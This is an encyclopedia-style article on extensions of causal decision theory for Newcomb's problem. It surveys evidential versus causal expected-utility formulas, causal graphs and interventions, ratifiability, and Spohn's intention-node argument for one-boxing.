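# Extensions of causal decision theory for Newcomb's problem and backward causation

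## Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) says that an agent should rank options by the expected value of what they would bring about. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks an option by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The two rankings usually agree, because when an act is good news, it is usually because of the act's effects. They differ in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about an agent whose choice someone has already predicted. On the usual reading, CDT favours the option whose takers nearly always leave with less money. Some writers have accepted that result, and some have given up CDT because of it. Others have kept CDT but revised the account of what causes what, or of what an agent chooses.

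### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. The being put the million in the second box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both or choose at random. The agent knows all of this and chooses after the being has set up the boxes.

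In most versions, the first box is transparent and the second is opaque, so "one-boxing" usually means taking only the opaque box and "two-boxing" means taking both. Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, saying only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in its power to predict.

| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

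People disagree about the answer, and often find their own obvious. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a *Scientific American* column, includes Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters from readers. Of these, 89 favoured taking one box, 37 favoured taking both, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or denied that the situation was possible.

### Two calculations

B is the act (taking one box or both), P is the prediction, and M is the money the agent ends up with. The table gives M for each combination of B and P. The agent is unsure only about P, and the two theories differ over which probability of P to use in the calculation.

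EDT uses the probability of each prediction *conditional on* the act, that is, the probability the agent would assign to it after learning that the act had taken place:

V(b) = Σₚ Pr(P = p | B = b) × M(b, p)

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, and suppose the agent values money in proportion to its amount. Then

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
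- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor can be far less accurate than this. If its accuracy is r, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000r, and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. One-boxing is therefore worth more when r is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance. Many of Gardner's correspondents arrived at the same cutoff, and Nozick reminded them that it shifts if the millionth dollar is worth less to the agent than the first.

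CDT uses the probability that each prediction would hold if the agent were to perform the act. The being has already made its prediction, and nothing the agent does now has any influence on it, so this probability is the same for both acts. Call the probability that the opaque box is full q. Then

- one-boxing: $1,000,000q
- two-boxing: $1,000,000q + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so an agent who is almost sure the box is empty ranks the options the same way as one who is almost sure it is full. CDT's founders wrote its general formula in several ways, but all of them give the same result in this case.

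One of the earliest statements of the idea is in a 1972 letter from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis, published in 1980 as *Letter to David Lewis*. Stalnaker wrote that an act can be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich" would treat that evidence as a reason to act. He favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, "assuming there is no backwards causation in the case".

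### Dominance, and when it applies

The case for two-boxing does not depend on the arithmetic. If the million is in the box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is better in every state of the world, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* one-boxing.

Dominance reasoning can go wrong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort either way, and that she should therefore not study. Her reasoning fails because studying affects whether she passes. Dominance therefore applies only when the states are independent of the acts, and the dispute between the two theories is largely about what "independent" means.

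For dominance reasoning, EDT requires the states to be *probabilistically* independent of the acts, meaning that learning which act the agent performs must not change the probability of any state. The contents of the opaque box don't meet this requirement. The states "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is incorrect" do, but neither act dominates when the table uses those states, since one-boxing is better if the prediction is correct and two-boxing is better if it is incorrect. CDT instead requires *causal* independence. The contents of the opaque box meet this requirement, but the correctness of the prediction does not, because once the prediction has been made, the agent's act determines whether it was correct.

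Nozick used a medical example to argue that probabilistic independence was the wrong test. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards scholarship. The son would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player, whether or not he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that the son should choose baseball because an academic career would be a sign that he will die young. The son's choice gives him evidence about who his father is without affecting it.

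The example is less decisive than it looks, because defenders of EDT can reply that the agent's inclinations already supply the evidence. A son who notices that he prefers scholarship has already learned most of what he could learn about the gene from his career, so acting on the preference adds little evidence. If that is right, EDT also recommends graduate school. Newcomb's problem is harder to answer this way, because it stipulates that the choice itself remains strong evidence about what is in the box.

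A second argument for two-boxing, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, involves a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whether the box is empty or full, she will advise taking both boxes. The agent knows this without hearing from her, and it would be odd to ignore her advice only because she is not there.

Nozick favoured choosing the dominant option, with a reservation in a footnote. He set aside the possibility of influence backwards in time, but granted that in some cases it might offer the only defence for refusing the dominant option.

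### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have a blunt reply, which is that they have the money. If two-boxing is so clever, why do two-boxers go home with $1,000?

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". In the textbook chapter's analogy, there are two buttons, marked "dark" and "blonde". Pressing the one that matches your hair wins $1,000 if your hair is dark and $1,000,000 if it is blonde (the original is in pounds). Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but it doesn't follow that dark-haired people should have pressed it.

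A one-boxer can object that hair colour is not up to the person pressing the button, whereas how many boxes to take is up to the agent. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue and locates the disagreement in what counts as a fair comparison. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, people who repeatedly one-box average $900,000 a round, and people who repeatedly two-box average $101,000. The one-boxer takes these averages to show who is choosing well. The two-boxer replies that one-boxers face far more full boxes, and that if both groups faced the same proportion of full boxes, two-boxers would average $1,000 more a round, whatever that proportion is.

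Each comparison assumes the answer of the person who proposes it, and Lewis more or less conceded this. He concluded that one-boxers need not even admit that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor could enrich the irrational. A predictor might announce that he will fill the box only for those he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. But if the agent believes him, the choice he rewards becomes the better news, and so the rational choice by that same standard, which contradicts the story. An agent who follows EDT therefore never expects the irrational choice to pay better, whereas an agent who follows CDT does expect this in Newcomb's problem, and one-boxers may still regard that as a defect in CDT. Lewis called the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality*, a much later paper on the argument, also finds that it fails to settle whether CDT is adequate.

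### Drawing the causes

All of this relies on a judgement about what influences what, and causal graphs are a way of writing such judgements down. A graph consists of *variables*, each of which can take different values, and *arrows*, each running from a direct cause to its effect. In Nozick's medical example, an arrow runs from the gene to the disease and another from the gene to the choice of career:

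disease ← gene → career

The gene is a *common cause*. It makes disease and career correlated although neither causes the other.

The *causal Markov condition* connects the arrows with probabilities. Under this condition, a variable is independent of everything that is not one of its effects, given its direct causes. For example, someone can learn a good deal about the disease from the son's career, but nothing more once they know whether he has the gene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes exceptions to the condition. Some pairs of quantum measurements violate it, as do variables that are not properly distinct. For instance, two sums that share a term are correlated, though neither causes the other and no cause in the graph links them.

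Graphs also let us distinguish *observing* a variable's value, which gives us information about its causes, from *intervening* to set that value from outside, which overrides whatever normally determines it. The notation for an intervention that sets A is do(A). On the graph, this intervention deletes every arrow that points into A and leaves the other arrows unchanged. If an outside force had assigned the son to baseball, his career would carry no information about the gene, and the probability of disease would not change.

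Here is the standard CDT graph for Newcomb's problem:

B → M ← P

In the standard graph, the act B and the prediction P both affect the money, and no arrow joins them. This graph cannot be a complete account of the situation. B and P have no causes in it and neither causes the other, so the Markov condition makes them independent, and the predictor could do no better than chance. Something must connect them, and the natural candidate is an earlier state of the agent, such as the brain state that the being examined, with one arrow to P and another to B. Applying do(B) deletes the arrow into B and leaves the standard graph. The earlier state still influences P, but the agent can no longer learn anything about it from the act.

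The two calculations now differ in a single term. CDT's version is

U(b) = Σₚ Pr(P = p | do(B = b)) × M(b, p)

Under do(B = b), the act is not evidence about the prediction, so the probability of a full box is q for both acts and two-boxing has a $1,000 higher expected payoff. If the agent instead conditions on the observation B = b, as in EDT, the probability of a full box is 99% for a one-boxer and 1% for a two-boxer.

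A theorist could separately question three parts of this argument for two-boxing: the CDT formula, the arrows in the graph, and the variable inside do( ). Stalnaker already concedes that the arrows matter in his proviso about backwards causation. According to Leslie (1991), there would be no paradox if the agent knew that one-boxing caused the earlier prediction of it. If the graph includes an arrow from B to P, the same CDT formula can favour one box. The standard graph takes the variable inside do( ) to be the bodily act, but an agent might be said to choose something behind the act, such as an intention.

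Not everyone would call the altered case Newcomb's problem. Gallow, in the review *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, notes that the philosopher James Joyce defines the problem to exclude backward causation, while Huw Price and Yang Liu hold that an agent in it should regard the choice as causing the prediction. This disagreement is partly about what to call the case. The more substantial question is how much of this picture, and which parts of it, a theorist can change before the theory is no longer causal decision theory.

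## The decision rule and the causal model it works on

Comparing different theorists' formulas for CDT shows how much of the theory is arithmetic and how much depends on a prior judgement about what each option would do.

### Four formulas for one idea

Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), who developed the proposal in Stalnaker's letter, weighted outcomes by the probabilities of *counterfactuals*, statements about what would happen if the agent acted in a given way. If "b > p" stands for "if the agent were to do b, the prediction would be p", their formula for Newcomb's problem is

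U(b) = Σₚ Pr(b > p) × M(b, p)

The act has no influence on the prediction, so "if I took both boxes, the prediction would be one box" is true exactly when the being has predicted one box. The probability of this conditional is therefore q, the probability that the opaque box is full. "If I took one box, the prediction would be one box" also has probability q, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher.

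Some counterfactuals are hard to assign probabilities to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin that nobody has tossed: perhaps it is neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, in which case the probabilities of the two statements need not add up to one. Lewis avoided the difficulty with *dependency hypotheses*. Each is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend, or fail to depend, on what the agent does now. With K ranging over these hypotheses, and V(b, K) for the value of doing b if K is true, his formula is

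U(b) = Σ_K Pr(K) × V(b, K)

In Newcomb's problem, the two relevant hypotheses are that the box is full whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever the agent does. The decision rule weights each hypothesis by the agent's unconditional credence (degree of belief) in it, so the weights are the same for both acts, even if the act would be evidence about which hypothesis is true.

Lewis's formula goes wrong if K ranges over some other set of states. If the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with fixed weights of 0.99 and 0.01, one-boxing scores $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same figures EDT gives. Gibbard and Harper's formula still works with these states, because the probability that the prediction *would be* wrong if the agent took both boxes is q, not 0.01.

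The do( ) formula is the one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. With the sum taken over amounts of money, it reads

U(b) = Σₘ Pr(M = m | do(B = b)) × m

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, explains where these probabilities come from. Let X be the earlier state of the agent that influences both the act and the prediction. The graph breaks the probability of any complete course of events into one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

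Pr(x) × Pr(b | x) × Pr(p | x) × Pr(m | b, p)

Intervening on B deletes the factor for B and leaves the other factors unchanged. Suppose half of all agents have a one-boxing disposition and half a two-boxing one, the disposition determines the act, and the being reads it correctly 99% of the time. Someone who *observes* an agent taking one box should be 99% sure that the box is full. Under do(B = one box), however, the probability of a full box is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, the same as under do(B = both boxes).

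### One rule, many accounts of what would happen

A fourth formula contains the others. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, writes the utility of an act A as a product of three things:

U(A) = C · would_A · D

C lists the agent's credence in each possible world, a complete way things might be. D lists how desirable each world is. The table would_A, which comes between them, has a row and a column for every world. The entry in row w and column w\* is the probability, if w is the actual world, that doing A would result in w\*. Either multiplication can be done first without changing the result. Multiplying C by would_A first moves the agent's credence from each world to the worlds that would result from doing A there, an operation called *imaging*. Multiplying would_A by D first gives the value of what A would bring about in each world.

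Gallow counts Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce as causal decision theorists because they all tell the agent to maximise this quantity. They disagree about would_A. For example, Lewis in effect fills in the table with objective chances at the time of the choice, and Sobel fills it in differently.

Newcomb's problem shows how much the middle term can matter. The problem has four relevant worlds, and the table below gives each act's value at each world on two accounts of would_A. On the standard account, the contents of the box would have been the same whatever the agent did. On the "matching" account, the prediction would have fitted whichever act the agent chose.

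| Actual world | One box, standard | Both boxes, standard | One box, matching | Both boxes, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, agent takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Full, agent takes both | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Empty, agent takes one | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Empty, agent takes both | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

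Both accounts use the same formula, which averages each column using the agent's credences. Whatever those credences are, two-boxing wins by $1,000 on the standard account and one-boxing wins by $999,000 on the matching account.

This flexibility means that the formula alone cannot distinguish causal decision theory from EDT. If every row of would_A contains the agent's own conditional credences, so that the entry for w\* is always C(w\* | A), then the product is exactly the value that EDT assigns to A. The formula is causal only because would_A is required to describe what the act would bring about, not what the agent would learn from it.

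### Rule, model and option

A proposal changes the decision rule if it ranks options differently from standard causal decision theory even when both use the same options and the same probabilities of outcomes under each supposed option. If the rankings agree once these inputs are shared, any earlier disagreement came from the causal or counterfactual model that supplies the inputs, or from the variable that the agent is taken to set.

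The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, later changed the rule by requiring that an option be *ratifiable*. An option is ratifiable if no alternative looks better, supposing the agent has finally decided on it. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, mentions ratifiability as one of the further conditions that more sophisticated versions of EDT impose.

The requirement depends on a gap between deciding and doing. Let B\* be the decision and B the act. To test an option b, suppose B\* = b and compare the values of all the acts under that supposition:

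R(b′; b) = Σₚ Pr(P = p | B\* = b, B = b′) × M(b′, p)

Option b is ratifiable if, once the agent has decided on b, no alternative b′ scores higher. Suppose the being predicts the decision with 99% accuracy and, once the decision is known, the act gives no further evidence about the prediction. An agent who has decided on one box is 99% sure the million is there. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and switching to both boxes is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. An agent who has decided on both boxes expects $11,000 from taking both and $10,000 from switching to one, so two-boxing is ratifiable. EDT with this extra condition therefore recommends two-boxing, although the causal graph and the payoffs are the same as before.

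The result depends heavily on the assumption that the act reveals nothing more about the box once the decision is known. If the being can also foresee slips between decision and act, the act remains evidence about the box, and the result may be reversed. Spohn notes that Jeffrey himself changed his mind about Newcomb's problem several times.

CDT has its own use for such a requirement in Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus case. A man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book, drawn up weeks ago from very reliable predictions, names a city. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he dies only if he is in the city the book names. If d is his credence that the book names Damascus, and survival is worth 1 and death 0, then staying is worth 1 − d and fleeing is worth d. Under CDT, he should flee if d is above one half. But as he settles on fleeing,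 he acquires evidence that the book names Aleppo, so d falls and staying begins to look better. As he then settles on staying, d rises and fleeing begins to look better again.

Neither city is ratifiable. If the book is right 99% of the time, a man who has decided on Aleppo should think he has a 1% chance of surviving there and a 99% chance in Damascus, and the reverse if he has decided on Damascus. A strict ratifiability requirement therefore forbids both options. One fix is to require ratifiability only when some option is ratifiable. Another is to let him toss a coin whose result the book's compiler could not foresee. Once he has decided to toss it, he thinks each city equally likely to be in the book, so no alternative looks better and the decision is ratifiable. But this second fix adds an option, so it changes more than the rule.

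### Is it only a name?

Most of the proposals for extending CDT are harder to classify than Jeffrey's. Spohn, for instance, argues that CDT itself recommends one-boxing, because the intention to take one box can cause both the act and the prediction. In an online discussion of a related proposal, one reader described Spohn's theory as an extension of CDT. Another replied that by CDT he meant only the calculation with Pr(outcome | do(act)), and that Spohn had changed only the separate "counterfactual reasoning module" that supplies those probabilities. The first reader answered that this was what he had meant. Neither disputed the mathematics, and they concluded that they were using the label differently. One applied "CDT" to the calculation alone, and the other applied it to the calculation together with the reasoning behind it.

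The label does matter, though, because a definition of CDT that mentions only the do( ) formula treats two different kinds of disagreement alike. Suppose two people both use the formula, but only one of them draws an arrow from the act B to the prediction P. She might draw it because she believes that the choice influences the prediction. Then they disagree about a fact, and the other person would take one box too if she persuaded him of it. Or she might accept that neither influences the other and draw the arrow only because choices and predictions nearly always match. Then she has put EDT's probabilities into CDT's formula, and no discovery about causes would settle their dispute.

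Spohn wants to avoid the second case. He denies that evidence matters to choice in general, and would not tell someone with a gene for both smoking and cancer to give up smoking. He also proposes two principles that a model must satisfy for the theory to count as causal.

His "no probabilities for acts" principle excludes from the model the agent's credences about acts she is still considering. An agent who has formed an intention may well then believe that she will carry it out, but that belief results from the intention and so cannot help her form it. This principle implies the "acts are exogenous" principle, that acts have no causes in the model. An arrow into B would require a probability for each act given the state of its cause, and the model contains no probabilities for acts. The result is the standard graph and two-boxing, unless the act affects the prediction.

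The pair is too strict as a definition of CDT. Gallow gives the agent a credence for every act and still gets the standard recommendation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce likewise holds that CDT does not need credences about one's own acts but that a deliberating agent may have them. The philosopher Isaac Levi disagrees, arguing that an agent cannot predict her own act while deliberating about it. Part of the problem is that such credences are hard to measure. A common way to measure a credence is to ask what bets someone would accept, but a bet on her own act may give her a reason to perform it, much as a thermometer can warm or cool the liquid it measures. This difficulty does not show that she has no such credence.

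Spohn limits his claim to versions of CDT that use ordinary probabilities of ordinary events, which excludes Gibbard and Harper's version. He also finds reasons to doubt both principles. People predict their own behaviour all the time (he is sure he will brush his teeth tonight), and anyone who adopts a plan makes later acts depend on earlier events. He therefore builds a larger model that includes the agent's decisions among the causes, and derives from it a smaller one in which the act again has no causes. All these theories share a restriction that is weaker than either principle. Whatever the agent believes about her own acts, the probabilities used to rank them must not make an act relevant to things it cannot influence.

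### Options as interventions

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that the two sides share a rule after all. Everyone, on their view, should rank options by expected value conditional on the option. The parties differ over what an option is. For EDT it is the act B = b. For CDT it is the intervention do(B = b), which they treat as an event in its own right, with an arrow into B and no causes elsewhere in the graph:

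I → B ← X → P

Here I is the intervention and X is the earlier state that the predictor examined. I has no causes in the graph and P is not one of its effects, so the Markov condition makes I and P independent. Learning that the agent has *taken* one box raises the probability that the million is there, but learning that she has *intervened* to take one box leaves it unchanged. So intervening to take both boxes has the better expected result.

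By the classification above, the whole disagreement is then about the option variable. Stern explains in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* that treating options as interventions is attractive because it lets two-boxers keep a truism they ordinarily have to deny, that people should choose whatever they expect to leave them better off. The debate then depends on whether a genuine choice is free of the influence of everything else in the graph.

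Schwarz argues in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that it need not be. An intervention in the technical sense requires a cause of the act that is independent of the other causes in the model, and such a cause may not exist. Suppose that the agent's disposition fully determines what she does, and that the being makes occasional mistakes only because it sees the disposition imperfectly. Then there is no independent cause to serve as I. The agent still faces a choice, unless real choice requires an undetermined will. Few people think robots have such a will, yet robots make decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to program them.

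His next objection is that an independent cause of the act, even if there is one, is the wrong thing to evaluate. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box, whatever her disposition. These fluctuations meet the technical definition of an intervention because they break the link between disposition and act. But she can't control them, and they don't respond to her beliefs or desires, so it would be strange to judge whether one-boxing is a good choice by asking what to expect if they moved her arm.

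These objections count against the idea that an intervention is an event the agent brings about. They count less against Pearl's use of do( ), which deletes a factor from a model and requires no event. A programmer can work out Pr(M | do(B = b)) for a robot whose circuits fully determine its behaviour, but she cannot then say that the robot is conditioning on something that will happen. She is supposing an act while ignoring its causes, much as Gibbard and Harper did with counterfactuals, and she needs a reason for ignoring them. Meek and Glymour had hoped to supply that reason by treating the act as actually independent of those causes.

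Independent chances also don't guarantee independent beliefs. In an example of Stern's, two meteorologists agree that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai are unrelated, but one puts the chance of each at 0.8 and the other puts both at 0.4. You know that one of them is right and trust them equally, so your credence in bad air is 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, this favours the first meteorologist by two to one, and your credence in bad air should rise to about 0.67. The same can happen with interventions. In a case of Schwarz's, the agent is certain that her intervention and the outcome are causally unconnected and have independent chances, but is unsure what those chances are. Conditioning on the intervention raises her credence in the outcome from 0.5 to 0.82. If she acts on that increase, she is treating her intervention as a reason to expect an outcome it doesn't affect,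 which CDT was meant to prevent.

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, repairs this by returning to Lewis. Each dependency hypothesis becomes a causal model, and the agent computes the value of the intervention within each model before averaging over the models with fixed credences:

U(b) = Σ_K Pr(K) × Σₘ Pr(M = m | do(B = b), K) × m

The evidence an act provides for one model over another no longer affects the decision. But Schwarz replies that do( ) is now unnecessary. The contents of the box are settled by the time the agent chooses, so the box can be certain to be full in one model and certain to be empty in another. Within either model, conditioning on the ordinary act B = b is enough to favour taking both boxes. He thinks causal models are useful as a precise way to state Lewis's hypotheses, without the interventions.

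In the later essay, Stern tries to save Meek and Glymour's idea by adding a condition called "chance transparency", which says that an agent making a genuine choice must be certain of the chance that she will choose each option. If every model she entertains gives her choice the same chance, then her choice is not evidence for one model over another, and an agent who is sure what causes what should treat her intervention as irrelevant to whatever it does not affect. This solves the problem of the meteorologists, but it requires an agent to know a precise chance about herself when she is least settled, and it does not solve the problem of the robot.

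Experiments have tested whether people think of their choices as interventions. Hagmayer and Sloman, in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, report four studies. In the first two, participants' choices followed the causal structure of a scenario rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices much as they treated interventions. Nichols and Danks (2007), in *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures*, describe an earlier experiment by Hagmayer and Sloman. Participants learned that an action A went together with a desirable result T. Some were told that A caused T, and others that a hidden factor caused both. The first group wanted to do A, while the second was comparatively indifferent, as CDT recommends when A has no downside. Someone choosing by the correlation alone would have favoured A in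 both conditions.

Those experiments described the causes to participants. Nichols and Danks instead had 48 students learn them from a series of cases about fertilisers and flowers, with a reward of $1 for each flower that bloomed. When only one of two fertilisers worked, 45 students chose it. When both worked but one was stronger, 39 chose the stronger. The students could evidently learn enough from observation to choose well, though their numerical ratings of the causes were often poor. The result does not help to decide between CDT and EDT, because the fertiliser that did more to make flowers bloom was also the better sign of blooming, so both theories recommend it. The two theories recommend different choices only in the common-cause design.

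Even there, the findings concern how people reason and do not affect the case of Schwarz's robot. They also do not extend easily to Newcomb's problem. People who regarded that choice as an intervention and accepted the standard graph should take both boxes, yet most of Gardner's correspondents favoured one box. Perhaps they did not think of the choice as independent of what the being had examined, or had a different graph in mind.

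## Intention nodes: Spohn's argument for one-boxing

Spohn was a two-boxer from 1976, when he worked out his own version of CDT, and for many years he accepted Lewis's answer to "Why ain'cha rich?". He later found that answer "self-pitying". He kept CDT but proposed a different graph for Newcomb's problem. The standard graph leaves out the agent's intention, which can have effects that the intended act does not. If the prediction is one of those effects, he argues, CDT recommends taking one box.

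Spohn's doubts came partly from a repeated version of the problem. In an earlier paper (2003), he imagined an agent who faces the boxes once a day for a hundred days. On the last day she has no future predictions to consider, so by the standard argument she takes both boxes. A being that understands her will predict this, whatever she does earlier. She therefore has no reason to take only one box on day 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. She ends up with $100,000 when she might have had $100 million. Spohn thought this absurd and traced it to the claim that only two-boxing is rational in the single case.

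### The toxin puzzle

Spohn first explains his proposal with a different puzzle, which is explicitly about an intention. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) described an eccentric billionaire who offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it. If you form the intention, the money will be in your bank account hours before the time comes to drink.

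By tomorrow afternoon the billionaire will have paid or not paid, and drinking will only make you ill. You know tonight that you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

In Spohn's version, the prize is $10,000, the illness lasts a few hours and the time for drinking is noon. At midnight a "cerebroscope", an imaginary brain scanner, detects whether you have the intention. Let D be the act of drinking or not drinking, F how you feel afterwards, C the scanner's reading and R the reward. A graph of these four variables has two separate parts:

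D → F  C → R

Drinking makes you ill and does not affect the reward, so not drinking is better whatever the reading was, just as two-boxing is better whatever the prediction was.

But this graph leaves out the intention, which is what the scientist pays for. Call it D\*. Suppose that you make up your mind only at noon, with the glass in front of you. The scanner has already produced its reading, so your decision influences only the act:

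D\* → D → F  C → R

A decision made this late should be a decision not to drink. The scientist, however, asked you to decide before midnight. If you do, the scanner detects that decision:

F ← D ← D\* → C → R

Now D\* is a common cause of the drinking and the reading. Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $1,000, the scanner is right 99% of the time, and you carry out whatever you decide. Deciding to drink has an expected value of 0.99 × $10,000 − $1,000 = $8,900. Deciding not to drink has an expected value of 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. You should therefore decide to drink, and at noon you drink "without wasting any further thought".

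This notion of deciding is demanding because it includes the intention to stick to the decision until the time comes and rules out planning to think again. In the 2003 paper, Spohn adds that if you even hope your body will refuse the toxin, you don't really intend to drink it, and the scientist may rightly keep her money. But someone who firmly intends to drink it and then gags on the smell has earned the reward, because they did have the intention.

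### Two graphs for Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction are correlated though neither causes the other, so a principle due to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach implies that they have a common cause. Ellery Eells, a philosopher who defended EDT, used this principle in 1982. Call the common cause X. On Eells's account, the agent's intention, together with the beliefs and desires behind it, is the complete cause of her act. X can therefore influence the act B only by influencing the intention B\*:

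M ← B ← B\* ← X → P → M

(M appears at both ends because the act and the prediction both affect the money.)

Eells then argued that the agent knows her own state of mind. If she knows that she intends to take one box, she may be 99% sure that the million is there. But once she knows B\*, the act gives her no further evidence about X, and so none about the prediction. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, whatever she intends, as in the test for ratifiability. Eells concluded that EDT, properly applied, recommends two-boxing. His argument develops the reply to Nozick's medical example of the son choosing a career.

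Spohn accepts this reasoning for Eells's graph. His own suggestion, which he calls "shamefully simple", is that the common cause need not be some unknown earlier state. It may be the intention itself:

M ← B ← B\* → P → M

Every arrow in this graph represents an ordinary cause that precedes its effect. If the being is 99% accurate, deciding on one box is worth $990,000 and deciding on both is worth $11,000. The agent should therefore decide on one box and, when she stands in front of the boxes, do what she has decided.

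Deciding on one box can be better even if the agent's intention only slightly influences the prediction. Let f₁ be the probability of a full box if she decides on one box, and f₂ the probability if she decides on both. Deciding on one box has an expected value of $1,000,000f₁, and deciding on both has an expected value of $1,000,000f₂ + $1,000. One box is therefore better whenever f₁ exceeds f₂ by more than 0.001. The being could base its prediction mostly on the agent's upbringing and still meet this condition.

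Which graph is correct depends on what the being examines, and the usual story leaves this out. In 2003, Spohn argued that a being with such a record is unlikely to base its predictions on something like the shape of people's noses, and more probably has roughly the theory of the agent that she has of herself, that she does whatever she finds best. He concluded that an agent *may* see her situation as his graph describes it, but that he could not say she should, because it is too unclear how the being works. In the title of his 2012 paper, he wrote that causal decision theorists "should" one-box. The earlier wording is easier to defend, since nothing in Nozick's story rules out Eells's graph. Spohn's graph also requires the agent to have decided before the being made its prediction, although in most tellings she hears about the boxes only afterwards.

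### Three stories about smoking

A causal decision theorist who recommends one box can easily look like a follower of EDT. Spohn answers this suspicion with three stories about smoking. In the true story, smoking causes lung cancer, and that is a reason not to smoke. In a story that decision theorists often tell, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke:

smoking ← desire ← gene → cancer

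He adds a story in which smoking is again harmless, but the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route that does not go through smoking:

smoking ← desire → cancer

In both invented stories, smokers get cancer more often than other people, although smoking does them no harm. A simple version of EDT, which considers only this correlation, advises against smoking in both. Spohn advises people who want to smoke because of the gene to go ahead, since giving up would not remove the gene. But if the desire itself causes cancer, he advises them not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

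His advice also differs from what Eells's reasoning implies. Someone who already knows that she has the desire learns nothing more about her risk of cancer by smoking, whether the gene or the desire causes the cancer. By that reasoning, she may smoke in both stories.

| | Gene causes desire and cancer | Desire causes cancer |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, using the correlation alone | Don't smoke | Don't smoke |
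| EDT, with the desire known | Smoke | Smoke |
| Spohn | Smoke | Don't smoke |

Spohn therefore counts a correlation between acts and outcomes only when it arises because the agent's own state of mind causes the outcome.

The last story also shows where his proposal is vulnerable, since people don't usually choose their desires the way they choose their actions. Someone who finds herself wanting a cigarette already runs whatever risk the desire brings, and smoking doesn't increase it. Spohn replies that a rational person who knew the causes would not have the desire in the first place.

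That reply is more plausible for intentions, since people do form intentions by deciding. But the values of B\*, which Spohn calls a "decision node", are whole states of mind, made up of the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention, rather than intentions alone. In 2003, Spohn proposed to understand "intending to do something" as being in a decision situation in which doing it is best. An agent can't adopt beliefs and desires on which one-boxing is best merely because it would pay to have them. She has to conclude that one-boxing is best by reasoning about her situation, so the theory must specify a situation in which that reasoning favours one box.

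### Removing a variable from a graph

The formal part of the 2012 paper is meant to explain how a graph with the intention in it and a graph without it can describe the same decision. It begins with the general question of which arrows should connect the remaining variables when someone deletes a variable H from a causal graph, whether or not the graph represents a decision.

Spohn keeps all the arrows that did not involve H. Where there was no arrow from S to T, he adds one in three cases:

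- S → H → T. H was an intermediate step between S and T, so S now appears as a direct cause.
- S ← H → T, with S earlier than T. H was a common cause, and its two effects remain correlated. The new arrow runs from the earlier effect to the later one.
- S → W ← H → T, with S and W both earlier than T. H was a common cause of W and T, and S was another cause of W.

The least obvious case has four variables. Suppose rain during the night (H) wets the lawn (W) and raises the river the next day (T). A sprinkler (S) also wets the lawn. Someone who doesn't know whether it rained can still use the wet lawn to predict the river's height. But a wet lawn is weaker evidence of rain if the sprinkler was on, so knowing about the sprinkler improves her prediction. The graph without rain therefore has an arrow from the sprinkler to the river, although the sprinkler doesn't affect the river. Spohn regards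 such cases as rare.

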